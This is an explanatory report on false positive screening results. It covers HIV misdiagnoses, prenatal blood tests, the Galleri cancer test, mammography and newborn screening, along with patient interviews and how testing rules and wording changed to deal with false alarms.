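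These women were in a study that checked every positive result, but in ordinary care a mistake can last much longer. Khan, Mafara and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of misdiagnosed HIV clients*, looked for such mistakes among 2,533 people enrolled in HIV care in Swaziland, now Eswatini. All of them had given blood before starting treatment, and the laboratory found no virus in 105 of the samples, which is unusual in untreated people with HIV. New tests showed that 14 of these 105 people were not infected, and nine of the 14 were already taking HIV drugs. The researchers couldn't trace three other people whose stored samples had raised doubts, so the true number may be slightly higher.

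Fourteen false diagnoses in 2,533 is a rate of about 0.6%. Khan and colleagues cite higher rates from evaluations elsewhere, including 3% in Burundi, 5% in Ethiopia and 10% in the Democratic Republic of Congo. About a third of adults under 50 in Swaziland have HIV, one of the highest rates in the world, and a high base rate keeps the share of wrong diagnoses low.

But false positive tests may not have caused most of these mistakes. The researchers interviewed the nine people on treatment, and six said they had tested negative when they enrolled. Two said staff had told them they were positive without showing them the result or explaining it. The ninth had gone for testing with a partner, and staff had shown the couple a single positive test. Memories of a test taken a year or more earlier may be wrong, but Khan and colleagues suspect clerical errors, mistakes in using the tests, and people's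 belief that they must be infected. A person who expects to have HIV may not question being sent for treatment. Knowing how to calculate the chance of a false positive would not have helped these patients, but a second test before treatment would have caught all of the mistakes.

### Prenatal blood tests

A prenatal blood test looks for chromosome disorders by analysing fragments of DNA that pass from the placenta into the mother's blood. Laboratories sell one test for many disorders, and the PPV varies enormously between them. Three sets of records show how much:

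- Liehr (2022), in *False-positives and false-negatives in non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT)*, combined published results from more than 750,000 tests.
- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Positive predictive value estimates for noninvasive prenatal testing*, studied 468 women who came to one hospital in Guangzhou, China, for a diagnostic test after a positive blood test.
- Taneja, Snyder and colleagues (2016), in *Noninvasive prenatal testing in the general obstetric population*, reported on 85,298 tests by the American company Illumina, where they worked.

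| PPV for | Liehr | Liu | Taneja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome (trisomy 21) | 90% | 86% | 93% |
| Trisomy 18 | 81% | 58% | 74% |
| Trisomy 13 | 56% | 25% | 50% |
| Too many or too few sex chromosomes | 45% | 41% | – |
| Rare disorders of other chromosomes | 16% | 17% | – |

The test tells healthy pregnancies from affected ones at least as well for trisomy 13 as for Down's syndrome. In Liehr's data, it gave 48 false positives per 100,000 tests for trisomy 13 and 77 for Down's syndrome. But trisomy 13 is much rarer, with 62 true cases per 100,000 tests compared with about 719 for Down's syndrome, so false positives made up nearly half of all positives for trisomy 13 and about a tenth of those for Down's syndrome.

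These PPVs are much higher than those calculated from the Canadian Harmony brochure, which were 55% for Down's syndrome and 6% for trisomy 13. That calculation used the number of affected babies at birth, but the right base rate is that of the people who take the test, at the time they take it. That rate is higher because many affected pregnancies miscarry before birth, and because women who choose the test tend to be older or to have other reasons for concern. Each disorder's false positive rate was also lower than the brochure's 0.1%.

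In the Guangzhou records, too, positives were more often right where the base rate was higher. Among women with no known risk factors, 36% of positives for the three trisomies were right, compared with 97% among women with at least two risk factors, such as being 35 or older and having an abnormal scan.

For most rare disorders, there are too few positive results to calculate a reliable PPV. Liu and colleagues recorded 11 positive results for four well-known syndromes in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing, only one of which was correct. An Australian genetic counsellor told researchers that her service had seen many women with positive results for one such syndrome after their family doctors had ticked an extra box on the form, but had "yet to get a true positive".

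These PPVs leave out the women whose results nobody checked. Illumina's laboratory reported 191 positive results for trisomy 13 but received the baby's chromosome results in only 84 cases, half of which were false alarms. In another 12, scans or other findings strongly suggested the disorder. Depending on how many of the remaining 95 babies had it, the true PPV could be from 28% to 78%.

### Pregnancies ended without a confirmatory test

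In prenatal testing, a false positive does the most harm if parents end a healthy pregnancy because of it. They can avoid this by having a confirmatory test on cells from the placenta or the fluid around the fetus. Repeating the blood test may only produce the same false positive, because it analyses DNA from the placenta, which can differ from the fetus's.

Nobody knows how many women end a pregnancy without a confirmatory test. Liu and colleagues list 18 other studies, in which the share of positives later confirmed or refuted ranges from 35% in an American series to 100% in a Chinese one. The missing results set only a very loose upper limit on unconfirmed terminations, because some of the women with missing results miscarried, some probably waited for the birth, and many had outcomes that nobody reported to the laboratory. Illumina received no reply about 589 of its positive results and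 didn't ask about another 356 because clinics or other laboratories had opted out of follow-up.

The clearest reports come from clinicians. For *Clinician views and experiences of non‐invasive prenatal genetic screening tests in Australia*, McKinn, Javid and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 health professionals in 2019 and 2020, most of them specialists in genetics or high-risk pregnancy. A couple of them mentioned parents who had refused a diagnostic test and ended a pregnancy after a positive screening result for a sex chromosome condition such as Klinefelter syndrome, in which a boy has an extra X chromosome. Many people with these conditions have mild symptoms and never learn they have one. In the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, the PPV for Klinefelter syndrome ranged from 39% to 96%, so some pregnancies ended this way are probably unaffected.

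McKinn and colleagues describe one case. After a positive result for a rare sex chromosome condition, a couple came to a hospital without a referral to ask for a termination. Their family doctor had told them that the result was more than 99% accurate. A genetic counsellor explained that the test was much less reliable for this condition and booked a diagnostic test for a week or two later. The woman didn't come, and the counsellor learned when she called that the couple had arranged a private termination.

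The doctor in this case seems to have made the mistake that surveys find in most doctors, treating the accuracy of the test as the probability that the result is right. The case also shows the limits of a late explanation, since the couple went ahead even after a specialist gave them the correct information in a long conversation. They may not have believed it, or they may have understood it and decided that they couldn't wait or that the remaining chance was too high. Whatever the reason, the hospital's records would show only a missed appointment.

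Seventeen interviews can show that such cases happen but not how often. McKinn and colleagues chose clinicians who dealt with unexpected results, and these clinicians would have heard of more such cases than most doctors. Liehr also suspects that the practice is widespread. He cites many reports of false positives discovered only after a termination, and notes that births of children with Down's syndrome fell sharply in Taiwan after the blood test arrived. The Taiwanese figures are weak evidence, because births would fall in the same way even if every woman had a confirmatory test first.

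### Blood tests for many cancers

Even when a disease is rare, most positive screening results can be right. In the English NHS-Galleri trial, just over half of the positive results from a blood test for many cancers were correct. In PATHFINDER 2, a North American study of the same test, 60% were correct (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026, *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test*). That study followed 32,007 people aged 50 or over for a year. GRAIL, which makes the test, sponsored it.

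| | NHS-Galleri | PATHFINDER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per person | Up to three, a year apart | One |
| Positive results | 1,801 | 287 |
| Of these, cancer | 937 (52%) | 173 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| Share of all cancers that the test found | 31% | 39% |

About 1.4% of the people in PATHFINDER 2 were diagnosed with cancer within the year, or odds of 1 to 72. The test's likelihood ratio was 109, against 8.3 for the mammogram in the mammography problem, so a positive result raised the odds to about 1.5 to 1. The trade-off for so few false alarms was that the test missed most cancers. In the English trial, the PPV had fallen to 46% by the third year. A first test finds cancers that have built up over several years, while later tests find mostly new ones, so a single round like PATHFINDER 2 probably overstates the PPV of yearly screening.

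The trial's public summary, NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?*, presents the result in a form supported by the experiments on explanation. If 200 people have the test, two will test positive and one of those two will have cancer. The test's benefit is less certain. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026) reports that, among 142,942 people screened with or without the test, it did not achieve the trial's main aim of significantly reducing the number of late-stage cancers, although the most advanced cancers fell by 14%.

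A false alarm from this test takes a long time to clear up, because a positive blood test only predicts where the cancer is, while a shadow on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look. In PATHFINDER 2, people with cancer were diagnosed after a median of 37 days. People without it waited a median of 70 days for the all-clear, and a quarter of them waited more than 121 days. Of those with false alarms, 46% had an invasive procedure such as a biopsy or endoscopy during the first stage of the search. Four had surgery, which found benign growths. Doctors also gave the all-clear to four people who were diagnosed with cancer before the year was out.

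The anxiety results are surprising given that wait. Participants filled in the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire, before the test, after the result, at the end of the follow-up tests and a year after enrolling. Anxiety rose slightly among people who turned out to have cancer, but had returned to its starting level by the last questionnaire. It did not rise among people with false positives.

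Nabavizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the test does little psychological harm, but the timing of the questionnaires makes that less clear. Participants had up to two months to return the questionnaire sent after their result, and by then more than half of those with cancer had been diagnosed. Their anxiety may reflect the cancer more than the positive test. Most people with false positives were still waiting for an answer, so a real rise in their anxiety should have shown up, unless it came in the first days and faded. There were only 114 of them, all volunteers in a study that paid for their follow-up tests, and 59% of all participants had a university degree. People who buy the test themselves may cope less well.

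Those people may also have nobody to explain the result. *Diagnostic Outcomes among Patients with Positive Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test Results* (O'Donnell, Kauffman and colleagues, 2026) describes the first 14 patients at a Boston clinic for people with a positive Galleri test. Twelve had got the test through an employer, an insurer or the company's website. Their most common complaint was that they couldn't find a doctor who knew the test and was willing to follow it up.

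Eleven of the 14 had cancer, a higher share than in either trial, probably because people who travel to a specialist clinic have more reason to suspect it. The other three had a median of five tests and got the all-clear a median of 98 days after their first visit. The clinic then repeated the blood test, and all three were negative. GRAIL offers this repeat free to people whose follow-up tests find nothing. O'Donnell and colleagues cite data in which 69% of such people tested negative the second time. None of them had developed cancer by the time of the analysis, compared with 29% of those who tested positive again. Repeating the test adds information here because it comes months later and follows a thorough search.

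Four of the 14 patients had first seen doctors who ordered the wrong tests or told them they needed no further testing. All four had cancer. O'Donnell and colleagues blame unfamiliarity with the test and don't report how likely the doctors thought cancer was. But a doctor used to mammograms, where nine in ten American recalls are false, could easily assume that a positive blood test in a healthy person is probably false too.

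## Interviews with people told they had a positive result

Screening records don't show what people thought when they learned of a positive result, so researchers have interviewed them. The interviews cover Galleri, where about half of positive results are correct, and mammograms and newborn blood tests, where most are false.

### What people heard when the nurse called

Marlow, Schmeising-Barnes and Waller (2025), in *The impact of cancer expectations on psychological responses*, interviewed 41 people who had a positive result, called a "cancer signal", in the English NHS-Galleri trial. The test also predicted which organ the signal came from. A research nurse phoned each person, named the organ and referred them to a hospital. The nurse's script stated in words that about half of the people with a signal turn out to have cancer (the PPV).

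The interviews took place a median of seven months later, mostly by telephone, when people knew the outcome of their tests. Marlow and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of people with and without cancer. Their table lists 21 with cancer and 20 without, but their abstract gives 20 with and 21 without.

Most people were shocked, since the trial had recruited only adults without symptoms. But they took the result to mean very different things. One man remembered the nurse saying he had "the early stages of cancer". Another, who did not have cancer, "just took it that I got cancer". Others assumed it was a false alarm. One participant, whose result pointed to two organs, believed both had cancer until somebody explained that two separate cancers at once would be very unlikely. A woman whose result pointed to the womb wondered whether the test was wrong, because she no longer had one.

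Some people changed their minds within days without learning anything new. One woman, who did not have cancer, was calm at first and then "totally convinced I was about to die". Another, who did have cancer, immediately thought so, then calmed down and decided the result could easily be a false positive. A survey that asks for one percentage would record what each woman believed at only one moment.

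Some participants acted on their belief that they had cancer. One woke at three in the morning to check insurance policies and bank accounts, and one man bought a luxurious watch to see his life "ticking away", though neither had cancer.

### Did they ignore the base rate?

People judged the signal mainly by what they knew about themselves. Many thought it must be wrong because they felt well, exercised or had never been ill. A man whose parents had both died of cancer was half expecting a positive result. People found the predicted organ believable if they already had trouble there. One participant with years of stomach problems described "a light bulb moment" when the nurse mentioned the stomach. A recent clear bowel test reassured one person but confused another, whose signal pointed to the same part of the body.

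These accounts suggest a different description of base-rate neglect from the one based on word problems, where people seem to ignore background information. The people interviewed use plenty of it, but it concerns their own health and family rather than the rate of disease in the tested group.

This is an interpretation, and Marlow and colleagues don't put it that way. They connect their findings to "lay epidemiology", the way people work out their own risk from family history, surroundings and symptoms. Because the full transcripts are private, the interpretation has to be checked against the published quotations, which only partly support it.

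Some participants did interpret their result using rates for people like them. Several in their seventies said a positive result was no great surprise at their age, which is a rough use of a base rate, since cancer is more common in older people. Others repeated the nurse's figure. One woman said she had "been given a 50/50 chance right from the start", so the diagnosis was no horrendous shock.

The nurse's figure also weakens the comparison with word problems. Someone who already has the PPV doesn't need the base rate, so these interviews can't show whether people would have neglected it. They do show how people used a PPV they had been told. One woman correctly recalled that half of those who get the call don't have cancer, and added, "I just thought I'd be one of them". She had cancer. She had understood the number but couldn't tell from it which half she was in. Many participants seem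 to have decided which half they were in using evidence from their own lives.

Feeling well was hardly a reason to estimate a chance of cancer below "about half", because that figure already described people who had joined the trial without symptoms. A few participants did have minor complaints, so somebody with none at all might reasonably have guessed slightly less than half. One participant who felt perfectly healthy never considered that the signal could be real, but did have cancer. Another was "99 per cent sure" that nothing was wrong, and was right. The interviews can't show how often such confidence was justified, because the researchers chose how many people with and without cancer to interview.

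### Looking for clues during the wait

A companion paper by Marlow, Schmeising-Barnes and Waller (2026), *Experience of NHS diagnostic investigation*, covers the same 41 people's accounts of their hospital tests. GRAIL, which makes the test, paid for the study and the researchers' salaries and commented on a draft, but Marlow and colleagues say the comments didn't change the findings.

While they waited, people treated the hospital's actions as evidence. One realised that the news was bad when cancer nurses came out to greet them instead of the doctor. Another drew the same conclusion when the laboratory sent a sample to a different city. One woman's signal pointed to two organs, and the second doctor asked whether she had heard from the first. She wondered whether the first doctor had found something and not told her, then reasoned that nobody would withhold very serious news, and in fact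 neither doctor had found cancer.

Participants found it hard to interpret silence while they waited for results. One expected a scan result within two weeks and had heard nothing by the fourth. After a call to the trial's nurses, the participant got the result the same afternoon. Another waited about 12 weeks for the all-clear. People with cancer described fewer such delays, although some waited anxiously for treatment. One man asked why the service could telephone people about a signal but not to say that everything was fine.

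Many participants praised the speed of the tests. One had a call from the hospital within an hour and a scan three days later. Participants often compared this speed with the long delays they expected from the National Health Service.

Some hospital doctors had never heard of the trial. One asked a participant, "You've been the victim of a trial then?" Another assumed that a patient sent for a colonoscopy must have had diarrhoea. The people interviewed had positive results in the trial's first year, and clinics reported fewer such problems later.

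Women called back after a mammogram look for clues in much the same way. *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?* combined seven interview studies from six countries. Women tried to gauge their risk from the wording of the letter, where and how soon the appointment was, what staff said to each other, and what had happened to friends. Some letters gave a risk estimate, which a statistician would look at first, but it was only one of ten such clues. A fast appointment shortens the worry, but a woman may take it to mean that her case is urgent.

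In England, the programme recalls about 4% of women screened, and about 77% of those do not have cancer, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*. Yet every study in the review included women who assumed the worst when the recall letter came. One reason is that they had gone to screening to confirm they were healthy, and many felt they were at little or no risk. The recall therefore surprised them, and some blamed it on faulty equipment.

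### After the all-clear

Most of the Galleri participants without cancer were greatly relieved, but some felt less relief because they thought it might still be there. One asked how the doctors could know that everything was okay. One man was angry that nobody had told him he did not have cancer. A third, after a bad cold and COVID-19, felt "a little niggle" about what else might be coming.

Several interviewees wanted to know why there had been a signal and whether it meant they would get cancer in the future. They could not get an answer from the trial. They had some reason to doubt their all-clear, because an all-clear after this test has occasionally been wrong. How long the doubt lasted seemed to depend partly on whether they were satisfied with their tests, what the consultant told them, and whether they had a plan for further checks.

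Women who had a false alarm after a mammogram generally accepted the all-clear, but they saw the false alarm as a narrow escape from cancer rather than an ordinary limitation of screening. Attendance records can't show this belief. Some women wanted a mammogram every year, or for the rest of their lives. One had heard that there was a shadow but nothing to worry about, and she kept wondering what the shadow was.

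A woman can go through a false alarm, learn that she is well, and still not learn that most recalls are false alarms. Doctors could tell her this when they give her the all-clear. The review found that women responded well to clear, thorough explanations, but it included no trials of them.

### Parents of newborn babies

Newborn screening usually takes a few drops of blood from a baby's heel and tests it for rare diseases. Parents often don't remember agreeing to it. *Absorbing it all*, by White, Boardman and colleagues (2021), brought together 36 interview studies and found that parents mostly saw the test as something that just happens after a birth. When the result was positive, the baby usually looked healthy. Many parents were too shocked to take in what the doctor said next. The terms also confused them, because in everyday speech "positive" is good news and "negative" is bad.

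The base rate matters even more in newborn screening for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) than in cancer screening. Babies with SCID have almost no working immune system, and without treatment they can die in their first year. Holder, Musa and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 English parents whose babies had tested positive for *Parental Views on the Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Results Following Newborn Screening*. The test missed no cases and had a specificity of 99.94%, but only 2.11% of positive results were correct. At those rates, screening 800,000 babies produces about 480 false positives and 10 true ones.

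The information parents got beforehand did not routinely cover false positives. A specialist then rang, often from a withheld number, and asked them to bring the baby to hospital, normally the next day. One mother said she and her husband took turns having panic attacks overnight. Most parents searched the internet against staff advice, and this usually made them more anxious.

One father did hear about the base rate. He remembered the specialist explaining that SCID was very rare and that, if the baby was thriving, the chance of his having it was "very, very small". Rarity was a much stronger reason than the baby's health, because babies with SCID look well at first. Holder and colleagues report that hearing about false positives helped to calm parents. But this father described the night before the hospital visit as really scary, with "no getting around it". Knowing that a result is probably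 false may reduce parents' fear without removing it, since even a 2% chance that their child has a fatal disease is frightening.

In the following months, some parents saw their child as more fragile. The child's recovery from ordinary infections then reassured them, because it showed that the immune system worked. Like the Galleri participants, they trusted what they could see in their own family, which in this case was good evidence.

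Knowing that a disease is rare can also lead people to dismiss a true positive. In *Experiences of Families Caring for Children with Newborn Screening-Related Conditions*, one family recalled that a clinician dismissed their child's positive result because the disease was "too rare", but the child had it. The clinician made the opposite error to base-rate neglect, relying on the base rate and ignoring the test. If a test has a PPV of 2%, someone who dismisses every positive is right 49 times out of 50 but misses every sick child the test detected. A positive result therefore still needs a confirmatory test, though a low PPV is a good reason to stay calm while waiting for it.

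### Patients-in-waiting

For some families, the confirmatory test doesn't give a clear diagnosis. Stefan Timmermans and Mara Buchbinder call people in this position "patients-in-waiting". For UCLA's *Patients-in-Waiting* (2010), they observed an American genetics clinic and interviewed parents and geneticists after newborn screening had expanded to many more diseases. Of the 55 families they studied, 24 had a diagnosis they called deeply ambiguous. Doctors could not say whether the baby would ever fall ill, or sometimes even what the condition was.

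A patient-in-waiting is someone who is neither well nor sick. Screening puts people in this position, and long medical monitoring keeps them there while doctors try to resolve the doubt. That doubt can come to affect how people see themselves. White and her co-authors also use the term for parents waiting for a confirmatory test. Some of these parents tried to learn everything about the disease, while others avoided information they might never need.

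*Psychological Impact of Presymptomatic X-Linked ALD Diagnosis and Surveillance*, a small study of families with an inherited disease that can damage the brain, found that the diagnosis was harder on the parents than on the children. It calls the parents "patients-in-waiting-by-proxy".

The term only loosely fits a family who get their answer the next day. It fits much better for a Galleri participant whose doctors found no cancer but wanted another scan in 18 months because "something showed up". The participant called this "a strange thing, really, between the two". Women whose mammogram is "probably benign" are in a similar position when doctors ask them to come back in six months. These people have to live with a changed probability for months or years, and a letter that explains the number well doesn't shorten that time.

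### The same number in different communities

Of the 41 Galleri interviewees, 37 were White British and all spoke English, so their way of reasoning could be particular to them. The best-known work on other communities comes from prenatal testing. Rapp's *Testing Women, Testing the Fetus*, a book on amniocentesis in America, draws on her more than a decade of research as an anthropologist in New York and her own experience of the test. According to Publishers Weekly, she studied women of many social, economic and religious backgrounds, including women who refused the test.

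Clinics offer amniocentesis largely on the basis of the average chance of a chromosome disorder among women the mother's age. *Testing Women, Testing the Fetus* opens with quotes from women who saw the need for the test differently. Dominique Laurent, a 39-year-old Haitian garment worker, says she doesn't smoke, drink or take drugs and eats good food, and asks, "What do I need this test for?" Her habits are good for a pregnancy, but they don't lower the chance of a chromosome disorder, which is many times higher at her age than for a young woman.

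Galleri participants in England reasoned in almost the same way. So did a Danish woman in the mammography review, who looked forward to her first screening because she was healthy and nothing was wrong with her. People in very different communities seem to share the idea that disease comes to those who are unwell or careless. Three quotations can't prove that, but they are evidence against treating it as a specifically Haitian or working-class view of risk.

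Communities may differ more in what people learn, and when. The other woman quoted at the opening, a 32-year-old African-American teacher's aide, is crying because nobody told her that she carried sickle cell, an inherited blood disease, until it was too late to test the baby. By then, no way of presenting a probability would have helped her. How screening is organised also matters. The mammography review found that women in Europe, where programmes send out invitations, were more passive about taking part than women in North America, who have to arrange screening themselves.

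Language is a more obvious barrier. A translator has to decide whether to keep the word "positive", which already misleads English-speaking parents, and a telephone interpreter has to explain a false alarm to someone who may never have heard of the disease. Reviewers have summarized what Latino people in the United States know about prenatal genetic testing and what they want from it, to help others write suitable material, but this work doesn't show whether such material changes what someone believes after a positive result.

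The people who most need such material are rarely interviewed. Holder and colleagues asked clinics to make a particular effort to recruit parents whose first language was not English, and offered information in other languages, but only one of their 22 interviews needed an interpreter, for Latvian.

### How common are these reactions?

Interviews can show that a reaction exists and why it makes sense to the person who has it, but not how common it is. Marlow and colleagues could choose only from the people who had returned a questionnaire (72%) and said they were interested in an interview (68% of those), about half of everyone with a signal. Nobody who died within six months could take part. The people interviewed already knew whether they had cancer, which may have changed how they remembered their first thoughts. In the mammography review, two of the seven studies recruited women because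 they had scored high for worry, so lasting worry is probably less common than the review suggests.

Studies that ask the same questions of people with and without a false positive give a better idea of how many people are affected. *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (Gram, Lund and Slenker, 1990) reports interviews with 126 Norwegian women who had had a false positive and 152 who had had a clear mammogram. Eighteen months after screening, 29% of the women with a false positive were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of the others. Seven women called the false positive the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Most remembered it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% would attend screening again.

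Studies of newborn screening are small and their results conflict. *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results* (Chudleigh and Holder, 2024) reviewed 24 papers, some of which found lasting stress and others only brief effects or even benefits. *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2012) found that 21% of mothers whose babies had a false positive thought their child needed extra care, compared with 5% of other mothers. A Dutch questionnaire study, *Psychosocial Impact of a True-Positive, False-Positive, or Inconclusive Newborn Bloodspot Screening Result*, found no difference in how vulnerable parents thought their child was. The two countries may differ, but only 20 Dutch parents with a false positive answered the first questionnaire and 14 the second, so the study could easily have missed an effect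 as large as the Chinese one. The Dutch parents with a false positive did remember the result with more negative feelings than parents whose babies had tested normal, and more of them thought newborn screening was unreliable.

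## How rules, wording and the release of results have changed

Most of the people in these interviews heard about a positive result before a second test had checked it. A health service can sometimes avoid this by withholding the first result until it has done more testing. American health authorities recommended this for HIV in the 1980s, and the HIV rules have become the most complete example of medical practice adapting to false positives without requiring patients to understand them.

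### What counts as a positive HIV test

In 1987 the US Centers for Disease Control published its *Public Health Service Guidelines for Counseling and Antibody Testing*. Before a laboratory could call a person positive for HIV, the blood had to react repeatedly on a screening test and then on a more specific test. This was usually a *Western blot*, which separates the proteins of the virus to show which ones the patient's antibodies recognise.

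CDC's figures show how much the full testing sequence improved on the screening test alone. Suppose 100 of 100,000 people have the virus, a rate at which CDC thought testing couples before marriage might be worthwhile. The screening test had a specificity of about 99%, so it would react for about 1,000 uninfected people and 99 infected people, and only 9% of the positive results would be correct. CDC estimated that the full sequence gave at most 5 false positives per 100,000 people under ideal conditions, which would raise that share to about 95%.

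The base rate still matters after the full sequence of tests. For low-risk German men in the 1990s, even a confirmed positive had only about a 50% chance of being right. The CDC also thought human error was probably the most common cause of false positives, and retesting a mislabelled tube of blood does not correct the mistake.

CDC's 1989 *Interpretation and Use of the Western Blot Assay* recommends that clinics give clients a positive result only after at least two screening tests and a more specific test on the same blood sample are all positive. A client whose first test was falsely positive would then never learn of it.

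The manufacturer of the Western blot, the second test, defined a positive result as one showing antibodies to three kinds of viral protein. When CDC compared four definitions on 424 blood samples, the strictest ones did not give a positive result for 21 people who had AIDS or other symptoms of infection. CDC therefore recommended a looser definition for clinics. The manufacturer's stricter definition suited blood banks, which usually know little about a donor's health and throw away any blood that reacts repeatedly.

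Blots that were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative became "indeterminate", and CDC's advice on them took the base rate into account. It considered a person with no symptoms or risk factors almost certainly uninfected if the blot stayed indeterminate for six months. A person who might have been exposed to the virus needed further tests after the same result. CDC also warned that some clients found the uncertainty distressing.

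### Letting people hear the first result

Withholding the first result works only if people come back for the final one. Results often took one to two weeks, and in 1995 a quarter of the people who tested positive at publicly funded American clinics never returned for their results. By then a rapid test could give a first result in about ten minutes, but a positive still needed confirmation at a later visit.

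CDC's *HIV Counseling and Testing Using Rapid Tests* (1998) modelled what would have happened if the clinics had used the rapid test for all 2.1 million people they tested in 1995 and told them the result at once. About 8,170 more infected people would have learned their confirmed status, but 8,301 uninfected people would have been told that their first result was positive. The last column of the table was calculated from CDC's counts.

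| Type of clinic | Share of clients with HIV | True first positives | False first positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family planning | 0.4% | 811 | 951 | 46% |
| Sexually transmitted disease | 1.6% | 9,014 | 2,224 | 80% |
| HIV counselling and testing | 1.9% | 12,753 | 2,718 | 82% |
| Other sites | 2.1% | 10,353 | 1,977 | 84% |
| Drug treatment | 2.9% | 3,151 | 431 | 88% |

The Public Health Service accepted this trade-off and began recommending that clinics give "preliminary positive" results before confirmation whenever the person would benefit, for example where few clients return or when a woman in labour has not been tested. The researchers expected 97% of people with false positives to come back and learn that they were uninfected. The other 3%, about 250 people a year, might have gone on believing that they had HIV.

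Under the 1989 rule clients never heard the result of the first test, so counsellors didn't need to know its PPV. The new rule required counsellors to explain that result. Some had told clients that they had "a good chance of being infected" or were "very likely infected". The second phrase suits a drug treatment programme but not a family planning clinic, where more than half of the first positives would be false. CDC told counsellors to consider both how common HIV was in their clinic and the client's own risks, the step that most doctors in surveys get wrong.

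### From two tests to three

Poorer countries with many infections diagnosed HIV with two rapid tests in a row. As treatment spread, fewer of the people tested had an undiagnosed infection, so the PPV fell. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on HIV testing services, 2019* (2020) told countries that they "should consider moving" to three tests once fewer than 5% of those tested were positive. By 2023, a WHO information note described using three tests as a recommendation for all countries, with a target PPV of at least 99%.

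The note includes a model of 100,000 people, 1% of whom have the virus:

| | Two positive tests required | Three positive tests required |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses | 47 | 1 |
| Missed infections | 10 | 12 |
| Inconclusive results | 41 | 87 |
| PPV | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Cost of testing | $365,198 | $366,830 |

The third test adds little cost because only people with two positive results take it. In the model, it cuts false diagnoses by a factor of 50 and costs about $35 for each one avoided, far less than a lifetime of unnecessary treatment. The factor of 50 is probably optimistic because the model seems to assume that the third test's errors are unrelated to those of the first two.

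WHO also advises against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. If they disagree because one reacted to a harmless antibody in the blood, the third may react to it too, and the diagnosis then depends on chance. In one study WHO cites, tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false positives.

WHO recommends that people be tested again before they start treatment, by a different health worker and ideally at a different site. This catches mislabelled samples and clerical errors, which further tests on the same blood sample cannot detect.

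The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières learned the need for such checks from its own mistakes. In 2003 and 2004 its staff began to find uninfected people in its HIV clinics. *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* (Shanks, Klarkowski and O'Brien, 2013) describes 53 cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Burundi and Ethiopia. For 47 of these people, the wrong diagnosis was corrected after an average of 484 days. Some had lost partners because of the diagnosis, and some had taken HIV drugs.

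The charity first improved its storage, training and supervision, but false positives continued. In 2005 it decided to add a confirmatory test that cost five euros and took two hours. In its first five months in Congo, this test overturned 34 of 330 diagnoses based on two rapid tests.

Most of the charity's clinics told clients that their first tests were positive but needed confirmation, and referred them to the HIV clinic immediately so they wouldn't drop out. Where false positives were common, staff explained the risk of one before the first test and ran the confirmatory test while the client waited. Staff also taught clients the difference between a false positive and a cure.

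They worried that admitting the mistakes would put people off testing. In Congo, the charity announced them in a press release in February 2005. An average of 373 people a month came for testing in the four months before the announcement, and 439 a month in the four months after. The comparison is crude, since other things may have changed in those months, but there is no sign that the announcement drove people away.

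### Prenatal tests: a warning in place of a rule

Prenatal blood tests have no equivalent of the rule that kept unconfirmed HIV results from clients. On 19 April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, published the safety notice *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results*. The FDA advised doctors not to diagnose a chromosome disorder from these tests alone and to arrange follow-up tests and genetic counselling.

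According to Hayes, a company that evaluates medical technology, the FDA issued a safety warning about non-invasive prenatal tests because some women had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone. The agency also knew of cases in which a later diagnostic test had found that the fetus was healthy. The American Hospital Association (2022) notes that the FDA had not reviewed most of these tests, which laboratories develop themselves. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Safety Warning Regarding Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing* (2022) reports that three American medical societies recommend them as part of standard prenatal care.

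Unlike the HIV rule, this advice applies after the woman has her result. A laboratory can run every HIV test on one tube of blood and report only the final result, but confirming a prenatal result requires an invasive test, so the woman must be told the first result to decide whether to have it.

A pregnant woman who screens positive may have good reason to refuse a confirmatory test. Navarrete, Correia and Froimovitch (2014), in *Communicating risk in prenatal screening*, gave figures for an older screening method that combines an ultrasound measurement with blood tests. Among 100,000 women, about 5,100 would test positive for Down's syndrome and 119 of those results would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 2%. If all the women with false positives had an invasive confirmatory test that caused a miscarriage in 1% of cases, about 50 healthy pregnancies would be lost. A rule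 requiring the confirmatory test after every positive result would therefore have done serious harm.

The newer blood tests have reduced this problem. Liehr's data showed 77 false positives for Down's syndrome per 100,000 tests, so at the same 1% risk the invasive tests would end less than one healthy pregnancy. But a woman who tests positive still has to choose between accepting the result, having the invasive test and waiting for the birth. She needs the PPV to make that choice, and Navarrete and his co-authors found that consent forms generally left it out.

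### Changing the words

Some changes in wording came from the HIV rules. WHO describes a single test as "reactive" and keeps "HIV-positive" for the diagnosis at the end of the sequence, while American clinics adopted "preliminary positive". *Check counseling skills with rapid HIV tests*, an article for clinicians, suggests telling clients that the preliminary result is positive but "we won't know for sure" until the confirmatory result arrives. This is true, but the client doesn't learn from it whether a false alarm is likely. By CDC's figures, a client told this would have a 46% chance of infection at one clinic and an 88% chance at another.

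Other tests now also use phrases that sound less final than "positive", such as "higher chance" in prenatal screening and "cancer signal detected" for Galleri. These phrases correctly suggest that more tests will follow, but none of them includes a probability, and in the trials of wording people could rarely work one out for themselves.

Advice available to American family doctors in 1999 already recommended telling patients, before any screening test, that many positive results are errors. It also recommended giving a positive result face to face, or by telephone if that was impossible. A letter was a last resort. It should come with a leaflet explaining that the result was probably harmless, and should never arrive at a weekend, when the patient couldn't reach the doctor.

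Official practice has followed this advice unevenly. The German mammography brochure warns women about false alarms in advance, but the English parents whose babies tested positive for SCID had received no routine warning.

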